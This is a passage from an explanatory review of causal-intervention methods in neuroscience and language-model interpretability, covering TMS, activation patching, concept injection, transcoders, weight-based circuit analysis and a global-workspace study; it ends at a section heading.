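Research on visual working memory, the ability to hold something just seen in mind for a few seconds, has a similar gap. Phylactou, Shimi and Konstantinou (2023), in *Causal evidence for the role of the sensory visual cortex*, describe an ideal test that would switch visual cortex off completely while people remember something and switch it back on when they have to answer. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is the closest researchers can get. Grassi, Bannert and Bartels (2024), in *The causal involvement of the visual cortex in visual working memory*, report that imaging consistently finds the remembered content in visual areas, but TMS experiments have given conflicting results. They still consider the causal role of visual cortex uncertain, even after two large experiments by Phylactou and colleagues.

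### Where a magnetic pulse acts

One reason for such conflicts is that a pulse also affects tissue beyond the area under the coil. Bestmann and Feredoes (2013), in *The Year in Cognitive Neuroscience*, review experiments that combine TMS with brain imaging. The activity a pulse triggers reaches neighbouring cortex within tens of milliseconds and then spreads to more distant areas. An impairment after stimulation of V1 could therefore arise partly in an area connected to V1.

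A pulse's effect can also reverse depending on what the person is doing, so "switching off" is a poor description of it. In one experiment, pulses over the left premotor cortex raised activity in motor areas on the other side of the brain while participants gripped something, but lowered that activity while they rested.

Researchers can use the spread to decide between explanations. The prefrontal cortex helps people remember things despite distraction, and it might do so by strengthening the memory or by suppressing the distraction. In an experiment that Bestmann and Feredoes describe, participants remembered faces while seeing distracting houses, or the reverse. Pulses over the right prefrontal cortex, timed to coincide with the distractions, raised activity in the face area when participants were remembering faces and in the house area when they were remembering houses. The pulses did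 not change the response to the distractions, which favours the strengthening explanation. The result shows that one area influences another, but not that memory depends on that influence. Experimenters usually give too few pulses inside a scanner to change behaviour.

### A decision signal that monkeys could do without

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether monkeys rely on the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) to weigh evidence. LIP seemed an excellent candidate because its neurons' firing rate rises while a monkey makes a decision. The monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving. Neurons in LIP closely tracked the forthcoming choice, while those in the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, were only weakly related to it. When the researchers used a drug to inactivate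 each area in turn, the monkeys' judgements became much worse without MT but did not measurably change without LIP.

The monkeys could thus do without the area whose activity best predicted their decisions. LIP might still contribute normally, with other areas compensating when it is inactivated. A drug acts for much longer than a single decision, which gives the rest of the brain time to adjust. Katz and colleagues found that the lack of an effect was stable across trials and sessions, which is evidence against gradual compensation. It doesn't rule out a substitute that takes over at once, or several areas that always carry the same signal in parallel. They also found that inactivating LIP did influence which target the monkeys picked when they were free to choose, so the drug was working.

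The result is strong evidence that LIP isn't necessary for this judgement. It's harder to tell whether an intact monkey uses LIP's signal, because a brain can use one area even when others could replace it.

### Adding timing to a connectivity model

An intervention can also test a claim about the order in which brain areas act. In *FMRI Effective Connectivity and TMS Chronometry*, de Graaf, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) showed participants simple clock faces and asked them to judge either the angle between the hands or the hands' colour. Only the angle task required spatial judgement, so the colour task was the control.

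The researchers first scanned 15 people with fMRI and applied Granger causality mapping, which looks for areas whose past activity helps predict another area's activity. For a frontal signal $x$ and a parietal signal $y$, a simple version of the model is

$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + b\,x_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is whatever the model fails to predict. If including $x$ improves the prediction, $x$ "Granger-causes" $y$. In every participant, the influence ran from the middle frontal gyrus to the posterior parietal cortex. The method can't tell whether such an influence is direct or passes through a third area.

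If the frontal area acts first, disrupting it should affect performance earlier than disrupting the parietal area. Thirteen of the participants returned for TMS, and the researchers gave three quick pulses over one area or the other at various times after the clock appeared. People tended to wait for the pulses in both tasks, so the researchers measured how much more the pulses slowed the angle task than the colour task.

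| First pulse after the clock appears | Parietal stimulation | Frontal stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| 67 ms | Slower | Marginal |
| 167 ms | Marginal | No clear effect |
| 267 ms | Slower | Slower |
| 367 ms | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Both areas contributed to the judgement, which the scans alone could not have shown. But the frontal area did not matter earlier, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the areas at any of the four times.

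De Graaf and colleagues suggest that the two areas exchange signals continuously, with the frontal influence being stronger. A pulse over either area would then disturb the whole loop at similar times. They call this explanation speculative. A less interesting explanation is that the model may have picked up an influence from before or after the half-second judgement, such as anticipation of the next clock, because fMRI, unlike TMS, is too slow to separate the two.

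The timing evidence is fairly weak. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance, and seem to have treated individual trials rather than people as the units of analysis. Finding no difference between two noisy measurements also doesn't show that the areas act at the same time. The data do count against a slow, one-way relay in which the frontal area finishes before the parietal area begins.

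### Activation patching

Networks allow much more exact interventions than brains do. One of them, activation patching, takes three runs.

Suppose a model has to complete "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to". In the clean run, the researcher gives the model this sentence and stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the sentence is "Ann and Bob met, and Ann gave a book to", which changes the right answer from "Ann" to "Bob". In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last word, with its stored value from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards "Ann", that activation carries something that affects the choice.

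A common measure is the model's score for "Ann" minus its score for "Bob", which we can call $L$. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $L$ is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, then $R = 4.5/6 = 0.75$. The result depends heavily on the choice of sentences. Both contain the same two names, so a head that only detects names has nearly the same activation in each, and patching it has almost no effect even if the task depends on it.

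This version of the test is about sufficiency, because it asks whether one clean activation is enough to restore the answer when the rest of the input is corrupted. To test necessity, the researcher reverses the direction, placing a corrupted activation in the clean run to see whether the answer gets worse. The two tests can disagree. Suppose two heads, A and B, pass on the answer, and the researcher patches only A:

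| How the model uses the heads | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Restores the answer | Does no harm |
| It needs both heads | Does not restore the answer | Spoils the answer |

A researcher who ran only one of the tests could miss A, because the first test doesn't detect it in the second model and the second doesn't detect it in the first. Katz and colleagues tested for necessity, so they would have got the same result in a brain where either of two areas is enough. In a network, a researcher can check for this by patching A and B together. They can also hold later heads at their original values so that those heads can't compensate for the change.

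"Sufficient" here means only that a clean activation from A, together with everything downstream of it, restores the answer for sentences like these.

### When a patch wakes an inactive path

Researchers often patch a single direction rather than a whole head or layer, searching for one along which swapping values between inputs changes the output as expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

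Suppose a made-up layer has two activations, $(a, b)$. The first, $a$, is 1 when the right answer is "Ann" and −1 when it is "Bob", but nothing later in the model uses it. The second, $b$, affects the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The rest of the model computes the answer and contributes $r$, which is also 1 for "Ann" and −1 for "Bob". The output is $r + 2b$, and the model picks "Ann" if this is positive.

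Now the researcher patches from an "Ann" input, with activations $(1, 0)$, into a "Bob" input, with activations $(-1, 0)$, along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activations are

$$(-1, 0) + \big[(2, 0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

So $b$ becomes 1, a value it never has in normal use, and the output changes from −1 to $-1 + 2 = 1$. The model now picks "Ann". A swap in the other direction changes "Ann" to "Bob" just as reliably, so the diagonal passes the test perfectly, even though the model doesn't use this layer in its usual decision. The unused activation $a$ determines the direction of the patch's change, and the normally inactive path through $b$ carries that change to the output.

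Patching the whole layer exposes the problem. It replaces $(-1, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$, which leaves $b$ at 0 and the output at −1. It would be strange for part of a layer to carry the answer when the entire layer does not. A researcher can also remove the part of $v$ that has no effect on later layers and repeat the patch. Here only the direction of $b$ remains, and $b$ is 0 on both inputs, so the patch changes nothing.

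Makelov and colleagues found such cases in a real language model, on tasks that involved choosing between names and recalling facts. They also presented a direction that seemed genuine, in a place where earlier work on the circuit had given them reason to look. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed that the examples justified calling the method illusory. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

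The example's arithmetic still holds. The reply is about how often the problem occurs and whether a direction must be misleading if later layers do not read part of it. In a real network, information may be spread over directions that later layers read to different degrees, so the model could still use a direction that has an unread part.

The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, but it changed what a careful patching experiment has to rule out. One assumption Lin and Liu looked for in their 2026 audit is that patching does not activate a dormant path. The formal limits of causal abstraction described earlier also apply to a good score from a flexible search, even when every patched value is ordinary.

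### Do models detect injected concepts?

Researchers currently disagree about interventions whose result is what the model says about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a model's activations on text about a concept, such as bread, and subtracted its typical activations to get a vector for that concept. He then added the vector to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model sometimes said it did and named the concept.

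One explanation is that the model detects something unusual in its own activations and reports it. A rival explanation is that the injection disturbs the model and makes it more likely to say yes to any question. The injected vector also makes the model more likely to talk about bread, so it would name the right concept without detecting anything. Both explanations predict the answer "Yes, it's about bread".

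Lindsey used several controls to separate the rival explanations. Without an injection, the model almost never claimed to notice one, so it wasn't just agreeing with the question. He also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. The injections didn't cause the model to get these wrong, which suggests they weren't making it more likely to say yes in general. Cases in which the model reports an injection before mentioning the concept are more informative, because a model that has already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

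Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength. Chance is unlikely to explain these successes, because guessing would rarely produce the right concept and false alarms were very rare. But the success rate is too low for anyone to rely on such reports to monitor a model.

The controls are evidence against a general bias toward saying yes, but they don't rule out a narrower one. An injection might make the model more likely to say yes only to questions about its own unusual states, where it is less certain than it is about ordinary facts. To test this, researchers could ask other questions about the model's state that it is equally unsure about but should answer with no. They could also inject random vectors of the same size. If the model reported these as often as concept vectors, it would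 at most be detecting a disturbance, and its ability to name the concept would need a separate explanation.

Patching could test the two explanations more directly. If the model detects injections, some of its parts should respond to an injection whatever the concept is, and the report should depend on those parts. A researcher could restore those parts to their values from a run without an injection, leaving the concept vector in place. The model should then stop reporting an injected thought but remain more likely to mention bread. If no patch could separate the two effects, the case for a distinct detection mechanism would be much weaker. The reverse patch, from an injected run into an ordinary one, should produce a false report of an injected thought. Before relying on that result, the researcher would have to check that the patch hadn't activated a path that the model never otherwise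 uses.

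## What connections and weights add to activations

An intervention can show that a feature affects a model's answer without showing how the model computes the feature. Suppose a feature is active on words such as "said" and "whispered", and removing it makes the model worse at predicting text around dialogue. The model may compute the feature by looking up a list of verbs, or by combining earlier signals such as "verb" and "just after a quotation mark". Removing the feature has the same effect in both cases. The experiment also doesn't show which later parts of the model read the feature, or what the feature does on kinds of text that nobody tested.

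Part of the answer is in the weights. Before its nonlinear function, an MLP neuron adds up weighted numbers $h_i$ from the residual stream:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

A recording of the neuron gives only the total. A total near zero can mean either that nothing relevant is present or that large positive and negative contributions cancel. The separate products $w_i h_i$ distinguish these cases.

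### A neuron that seems to detect speech verbs

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) analyzes neuron 2461 in a small transformer trained on simple stories, with about 98% of its weights forced to zero. The neuron's value before the nonlinear function averages −2.0. It rises to between 3.5 and 3.9 on words such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and falls to around −7 on "is" and "are". From these activations, most people would call it a detector of speech verbs.

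The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. To find out when one of them matters, the researchers set it to zero and noted where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote a short rule for them, such as "the token is a speech verb". To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere, restored it only where the rule held, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

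$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}.$$

Here $CE$ is the model's average next-token loss. $CE_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $CE_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $CE_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds. A rule is good if restoring the weight where it holds gives a recovery of at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else gives at most 0.25. The rule can cover at most half of the text, because a rule that covered all of it would recover everything.

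The 20 weights with the strongest effects fell into five groups:

| Weights | Where they matter | Role in the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | "said", "roared", "whispered", "shouted" | Raise it on speech verbs |
| 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood" | Lower it on verbs of thinking |
| 1 | "would", "could" | Lowers it on modal verbs |
| 7 | Commas and full stops between clauses | Contribute to its lowest values |
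| 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action | Respond to particular words |

The label "speech-verb detector" correctly describes when the neuron is most active but doesn't explain how the neuron avoids responding to similar words. Suppose one input adds 3 on any verb that often accompanies dialogue, and another subtracts 3 on verbs of thinking. The neuron then receives a total of 0 on both "thought" and "table". If further training removed the negative weight, the neuron would begin to respond to "thought" but not to "table". Even without that change, it would respond to an unusual verb of thinking that the negative input missed. Nobody could predict either response from the original activations.

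The explanation for "is" and "are" is less secure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that the punctuation weights account for much of the drop on these words, which often come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop in the stories. But an MLP processes each position separately, so a punctuation weight can lower the neuron's activation at "is" only if the residual stream there contains information about the earlier punctuation, perhaps copied by an attention head. Listing the products $w_i h_i$ at "is" would show how much the punctuation weights contribute to the drop.

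Some of the rules are also weak. The rule for "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of its weight's effect. The rule for "as" recovered 122%, which can happen when a weight helps where the rule holds and does slight harm elsewhere. The study doesn't decompose the neuron's output weights, so it doesn't establish which later parts of the model use the neuron's output. Although the study explains individual weights, its evidence comes from removing weights while the model processes text, which shows when a weight matters but not what it computes.

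### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the same test to samples of weights from four models. The two story models make the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, but only one was trained to be sparse.

| Model | Rule works on the text it came from | Rule works on one new sample | Rule works reliably across ten new samples |
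|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact figures.

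A weight may also fail the test because the rules are too simple. One weight in the Python model helps stop it from closing a string too early. The best score was −0.98 when a rule could refer only to the current token, since the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The score rose to 0.83 when rules could look back up to eight tokens.

The weights in ordinary models may still be informative despite the low rates. Features in these models usually run across many neurons, so a single weight may serve several features at once, and one short rule would then be unlikely to describe it. Neuron 2461 therefore shows that activation-based labels can hide opposing inputs, but not how often they do so in ordinary models. To study the connections in those models, researchers first need a better unit than the single weight.

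### How researchers build an attribution graph

One such unit is a transcoder feature. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder stands in for part of the model's computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits.

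Each feature $s$ has an encoder vector $e_s$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_s$, which it adds to the residual stream. If its activation is $a_s$, its direct effect on the input of a later feature $t$ at the same token is

$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

The activation $a_s$ depends on the prompt, but the weights fix the product $d_s \cdot e_t$. For example, if $a_s$ is 4 and the product is 1.5, feature $s$ adds 6 to the input of $t$.

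Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used effects of this kind to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind a model's output on one prompt. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and can write to any later MLP's output.
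2. Run the original model on the prompt. Keep its attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, and add whatever the substitute gets wrong as separate error terms, so that the substitute matches the original on this prompt.
3. Calculate the effect of every active feature on every later one and on the output. With the attention patterns fixed, these effects are linear and add up.
4. Prune the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
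5. Suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The last step is an intervention like those in activation patching, but the graph provides predictions about the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what a head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended to that word. A graph for one prompt also may not apply to others.

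### Reading the weights directly

The product $d_s \cdot e_t$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so researchers can calculate it without running the model. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a method called WeightLens to test how much this product reveals. For each transcoder feature, the method finds tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to it. It uses these to list tokens that should activate the feature, then runs the model on each token alone and keeps those that activate it.

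WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In a comparison on about 250 features per layer in Gemma, these weight-based descriptions were at least as good as activation-based ones for writing new text that activated the feature. The activation-based descriptions covered more of the situations in which a feature was active, because many features depend on context beyond a single token. Both kinds did poorly at predicting how changing a feature would alter the model's output.

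Golimblevskaia and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a Gemma feature in layer 20 that responds to "all". They built an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all" and a second graph from the weights alone. Two strong connections from earlier features appeared in both graphs. One came from a layer-18 feature that also responds to "all". On this prompt, that feature contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature, and the word itself directly contributed 8.91.

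The weights alone would have misidentified that direct contribution. The tokens with the strongest direct connections to the layer-20 feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activated it. For the layer-18 feature, the most strongly connected tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL", as expected. The agreement between the graphs supports the connection between the two features, but it is only partly independent evidence because both graphs use the same transcoders.

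### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Some researchers avoid substitutes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 of them in each of 32 layers. Many researchers had assumed such circuits would be too large to be useful because information is spread across so many neurons.

The test was subject–verb agreement, as in "The parents are". Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If $m$ is the size of that preference, then

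$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference when every neuron is at its average. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Fixing just those neurons instead removed nearly all of the preference. This was about as economical as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features. The attention heads kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons aren't the entire mechanism.

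Arora and colleagues made two choices that kept the circuits this small. They used the neurons' activations instead of the MLP's output, in which each number mixes many neurons. This alone reduced the circuits by a factor of about 100. They also estimated effects with RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. When they tested the connections as well, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness above 80%, so even a small set of neurons can have too many connections to inspect by eye.

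Arora and colleagues then repeated an earlier Anthropic study in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. That study used a cross-layer transcoder and found a step for "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". In the repeat, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups like those in the earlier study. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not.

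The match between the researchers' groups and those in the Anthropic study is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups that study had found. The interventions are better evidence, since the choice of labels can't make the model name a different capital. Beyond the Dallas question, changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions the researchers tried.

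| | Attribution graph with transcoders | WeightLens | Neuron circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sparse feature | Sparse feature | MLP neuron |
| Inputs needed | One prompt | Single tokens, as a check | One prompt or a set |
| Fits best | The steps behind one answer | Features tied to particular words | Steps that a few neurons control |
| Main weakness | The substitute may compute differently from the model | A strong connection may be irrelevant | Circuits are hard to read and summarise |

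### Same outputs, different computation

A transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of an MLP, and there may be several ways to do that. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary results, shows how one can learn the wrong way. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

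where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

A simplified version of Olah's example has three numbers, none of them negative. Suppose the training data contain inputs with at most one nonzero number, between 0 and 1, and also many copies of (1, 1, 1). A transcoder could fit all of them with four features. One is a memory of the repeated input,

$$M = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2),$$

which adds its activation to all three outputs. The other three handle the remaining inputs. The feature for the first output is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, and those for the second and third have the same form.

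| Input | Original output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0), not in the training data | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder matches every training output exactly. Training also favours this solution because it rewards few active features, and on (1, 1, 1) the transcoder activates only one feature, while the original uses three neurons. A graph built on the transcoder would show the model recognising a familiar pattern, though the original never does this. In Olah's experiment, such a memory feature appeared when the repeated input made up 5% of the data. Without the repetition, the transcoder learned almost exactly the original's method.

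Changing the feature's output would not reveal the problem. If a researcher removes what $M$ contributes on (1, 1, 1), later layers receive (0, 0, 0), just as they would if the researcher silenced the three original neurons. The experiment can therefore confirm how the model uses the output but not how the MLP produced it. Changing the input is more informative, because raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 changes only the first output of the original but all three outputs of the transcoder.

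Olah used this difference to improve the training. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original,

$$\left\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\rVert_F^2,$$

removed the memory feature, although some of the other features remained slightly off. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where some small effects in the Jacobian are side effects of storing many features in the same neurons.

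An ordinary transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which limits how far its method can diverge from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because one feature can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy network of logical operations, such transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs. In the Dallas case, the graph would run straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" even though the model goes through "Texas".

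This makes the Texas finding slightly stronger, since an error of that kind would hide the intermediate step rather than produce a false one. Arora and colleagues also found the step in a different model without using a transcoder. But both studies held attention patterns fixed and traced effects through a linear approximation, so those choices could have caused the same errors in both.

### Connections that may never matter

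Reading weights has the opposite risk of finding a connection that has no effect on real inputs. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the vectors of unrelated features often overlap a little, which makes $d_s \cdot e_t$ nonzero by accident. The effect also depends on $a_s$, so even a large product changes nothing if feature $s$ is never active at a token where feature $t$ could be.

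Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 21 of Gemma that responds mainly to insects that live on plants, but has one of its strongest connections from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Their single-token check filters out connections like this, but it can also discard real ones. For example, a feature for plotting code in Python has a strong connection from an earlier feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the plotting feature on its own, but they might do so inside a program. The weights show that the connection exists, but finding out whether the model uses it requires activations on suitable inputs.

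One remedy is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues tried this and got values that often differed greatly from the raw weights. The weighted values also depend on the text used to calculate them, so this remedy loses the main advantage of reading weights.

A search of ordinary text can't prove that a connection never matters. On 5,000 stories, 66 of neuron 2461's 86 input weights had no effect above the measurement noise, but some of them may matter on text unlike those stories. Such weights give an auditor looking for rare behaviour a reason to construct new inputs, but they aren't a finding in themselves.

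### A global workspace in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) combines activations, interventions and weights to support a single claim, that language models have something like the workspace in global neuronal workspace theory, one of the theories the Cogitate Consortium tested. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a small set of representations that a model can report, control and use in many kinds of reasoning. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

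They found the candidates with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it averages how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final layer at the same token or a later one:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

$J_\ell$ is averaged over 1,000 prompts. Combining it with the matrix that turns the final layer's activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few such directions the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations.

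| Kind of evidence | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Apply the lens while Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21, 42 and 49 become prominent in that order across the layers |
| Changing activations | Swap "spider" for "ant" when the model must give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs | The answer changes from 8 to 6; similar swaps work on 70% of 50 questions |
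| Removing activations | Remove the ten strongest lens directions at each token | In the strongest version, two-step reasoning falls to near zero, while judging sentiment barely changes |
| Reading weights | Measure how strongly the next MLP responds to lens directions | Up to about ten times as strongly as to random directions |
| Removing connections | Ablate the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best relay lens directions | Reports of an injected concept fall from 54% to 9% |

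One of several controls tests whether the swaps would work equally well with any representation of a concept, which would mean the J-space isn't special. Gurnee and colleagues split ordinary concept vectors into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder, then scaled both to the same size. When they asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

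They repeated the comparison for unspoken steps in reasoning. The J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and the remainder changed it in 28%. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, so the remainder seems to work mostly by influencing the J-space.

Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer. Another possible explanation was that the vector for "spider" already contains a trace of "8", so that swapping it replaces the answer directly.

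In the most informative test, the researchers checked whether the J-space merely holds a copy of everything the model knows. They gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in both kinds of task, so seeing it in the readout did not show whether the task depended on it.

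Controls on the weights were also reasonably thorough. Lens directions had distinctive relay heads, but the same directions after a random rotation did not. Ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers left reports of injected concepts intact. Still, some of the weight evidence follows from how the lens works. It selects directions by their average effect on the output, which requires later parts of the model to respond to them. A random rotation removes that property, so the rotation control can't show how much of the strong response is due to a workspace.

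To check whether the workspace layers were an artefact of the lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names and measured its activations without the lens. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From just over a third of the way through the model, they were usually close to the activations for one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but the researchers say it's unclear whether it mirrors the sharp competition the theory describes in the brain.

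The comparison with the brain has other gaps. The broadcast happens in one pass through the layers, without feedback loops, and the study doesn't show that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate specialised modules. Most of the same results also fit a less ambitious reading, that models have a shared format for concepts they might put into words and many of their circuits use it. The study takes no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

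Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond to its work and introduces them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was under way, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. This is a useful check, but they helped to develop the workspace theory, and supporters of a rival theory might have asked for different experiments.

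When the researchers swapped one concept for another across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, for reasons that remain unresolved. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them inside the workspace in a form that the lens misses. Researchers could test this by finding the number representation with another method and swapping that instead. If the swap changed the model's arithmetic, its verbal reports and its answers to unrelated questions about the number, the lens would probably have missed part of the workspace. If it changed only the arithmetic, the model would more likely be calculating outside the workspace.

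## How the size of the unit changes the answer

Researchers can trace a circuit through whole attention heads and MLPs, or through the individual neurons inside the MLPs. This choice can change the conclusion as well as the level of detail. A model may seem to use the same components for unrelated tasks when researchers trace units of one size, but separate components for each task when they trace units of another.

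In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this in five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, indirect object identification, choosing an object's colour from lettered options, and answering school science questions from an easy set and a hard set.

Every part of the model received a score on each of 1,000 examples of a task, and the top 10% formed the circuit for that example. The circuit for the task contained the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. One version of the analysis used attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and another used MLP neurons.

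One of their scoring methods was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the results of activation patching without patching each part in turn. It multiplies the difference between a part's activations on a clean and a corrupted prompt by the gradient, which is how fast the model's score for the right answer changes as the activation changes. The gradient at a single point can be misleading, so EAP-IG averages it over five points between the two prompts.

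Li and Subramani then calculated three quantities. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task's circuit $S$:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Necessity compares the model's accuracy without $S$ to its accuracy without a random set $R$ of the same size and mix of parts, taken from outside the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{without }R} - \text{acc}_{\text{without }S}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}.$$

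The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed instead. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 35 without another task's circuit, the gap is 25 points.

| EAP-IG circuits | Heads and whole MLPs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
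| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits were nearly the same from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits varied greatly between examples, but removing them mainly hurt performance on the task they came from. Both kinds of circuit were necessary on average, so testing only for necessity would not have revealed this difference. The pattern held when Li and Subramani set the removed parts to their average activations instead of zero.

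### What the coarse circuits share

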